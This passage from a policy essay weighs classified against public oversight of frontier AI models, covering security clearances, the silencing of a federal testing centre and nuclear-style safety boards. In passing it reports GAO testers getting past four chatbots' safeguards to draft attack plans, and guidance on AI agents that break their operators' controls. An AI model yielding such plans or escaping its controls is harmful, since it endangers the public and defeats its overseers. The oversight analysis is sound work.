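Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, objects mainly to executive control. She told Marcus that criteria known only to a few powerful people in politics and business were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. Presidents already have this kind of control over intelligence oversight through their legal authority over security clearances, and George W. Bush stopped an internal inquiry for eighteen months by refusing them. A reviewer who lost a clearance would lose access to every classified review at once, whereas a private reviewer whom one developer shuts out can still work with another.

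The recent history of the government's own testing centre supports her. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department, tests new models on a budget of $10 million a year. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more money and attention.

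Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Nobody has shown that classification was the reason, and an administration can silence a civil service body without it. Classification would add a legal barrier to disclosure, because an employee who disagreed with the silence could then go to prison for breaking it.

Clearances also take a long time. According to government figures, the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took about 250 days on average in late 2024, and the fastest 90% of Secret cases took about 140. The government can issue interim clearances sooner, but under Executive Order 14409 developers need to give it access for at most 30 days. An expert who applied for a Top Secret clearance at the start of that period would typically get it about seven months after the review ended. If the Hugging Face investigators had needed new clearances, they would probably still have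 been waiting when their report came out.

A government agency or a cleared company must also sponsor a reviewer's application for clearance, so the government would choose who might review. Normally only American citizens qualify, although officials can give foreigners limited access in rare cases. The citizenship requirement matters more in AI than in most fields. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that only about 37% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States. Many of the others have since become citizens, but excluding the rest would remove much of the available expertise. American agencies could share secrets with the British government, and through it with the UK AI Security Institute, but would find it harder to share them with a private group such as Apollo Research, which began in London.

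Classification would probably harm public reporting most. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack came out about six weeks later. If officials had run the investigation, they could have classified much of what METR published because it described vulnerabilities in computer systems. OpenAI did cut parts of METR's account, but METR had the right to tell readers about the cuts.

### Classifying only the dangerous detail

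As a compromise, the government could classify how an attack works, or the questions in a test, and publish the conclusion. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, did roughly this in a report released on November 18. Its investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours of testing each, and assembled largely viable plans for attacks with an explosive or on the electricity grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the office withheld its prompts and methods, and did not name the platforms in its detailed findings.

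Readers still learned that all four platforms could help an attacker and that the developers had replied. They also learned that the office agreed with Anthropic that the office's trials were too few to compare the platforms. Hiding which platform did what is harder to justify on security grounds than hiding the prompts, though the small number of trials was a reason not to rank the platforms.

The security agencies can also publish guidance openly. On October 16 the testing centre, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' controls. They advise developers to bring in independent auditors and, where appropriate, to share details of incidents with the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

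In the case of the June order, the Commerce Department could have said publicly on June 12 that someone had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without describing how it worked. Attackers would have learned only that a weakness existed, which they could already infer from the sudden shutdown. Customers would have known the reason for the shutdown, and outside experts could have debated whether it was justified.

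Some details are harder to divide between public and classified. Publishing the NSA's exact threshold might let a developer tune a model to stay just below it, but hiding the threshold prevents the public from checking that the agency treats all developers alike. An outside assessor with a clearance, as Liu proposes, could compare the decisions and say publicly whether they were consistent, which METR could not do.

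The larger difficulty is who decides what stays secret. Agencies already have to release the parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, yet the government withheld all seven pages of the framework. An official who prefers secrecy can find a reason to call almost any sentence inseparable. If the executive made the decision, a split system could become fully classified without any change in the law.

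Congress has already set up oversight of secret work in nuclear weapons, where secrecy is strictest. In 1988 it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose cleared staff inspect the plants that make and maintain the weapons. The board cannot reveal a weapon's design, but it publishes its safety recommendations, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject them. In 2018 an Energy Department order limited the board's access to information. The board's members said so publicly, and Congress strengthened its right of access the following year.
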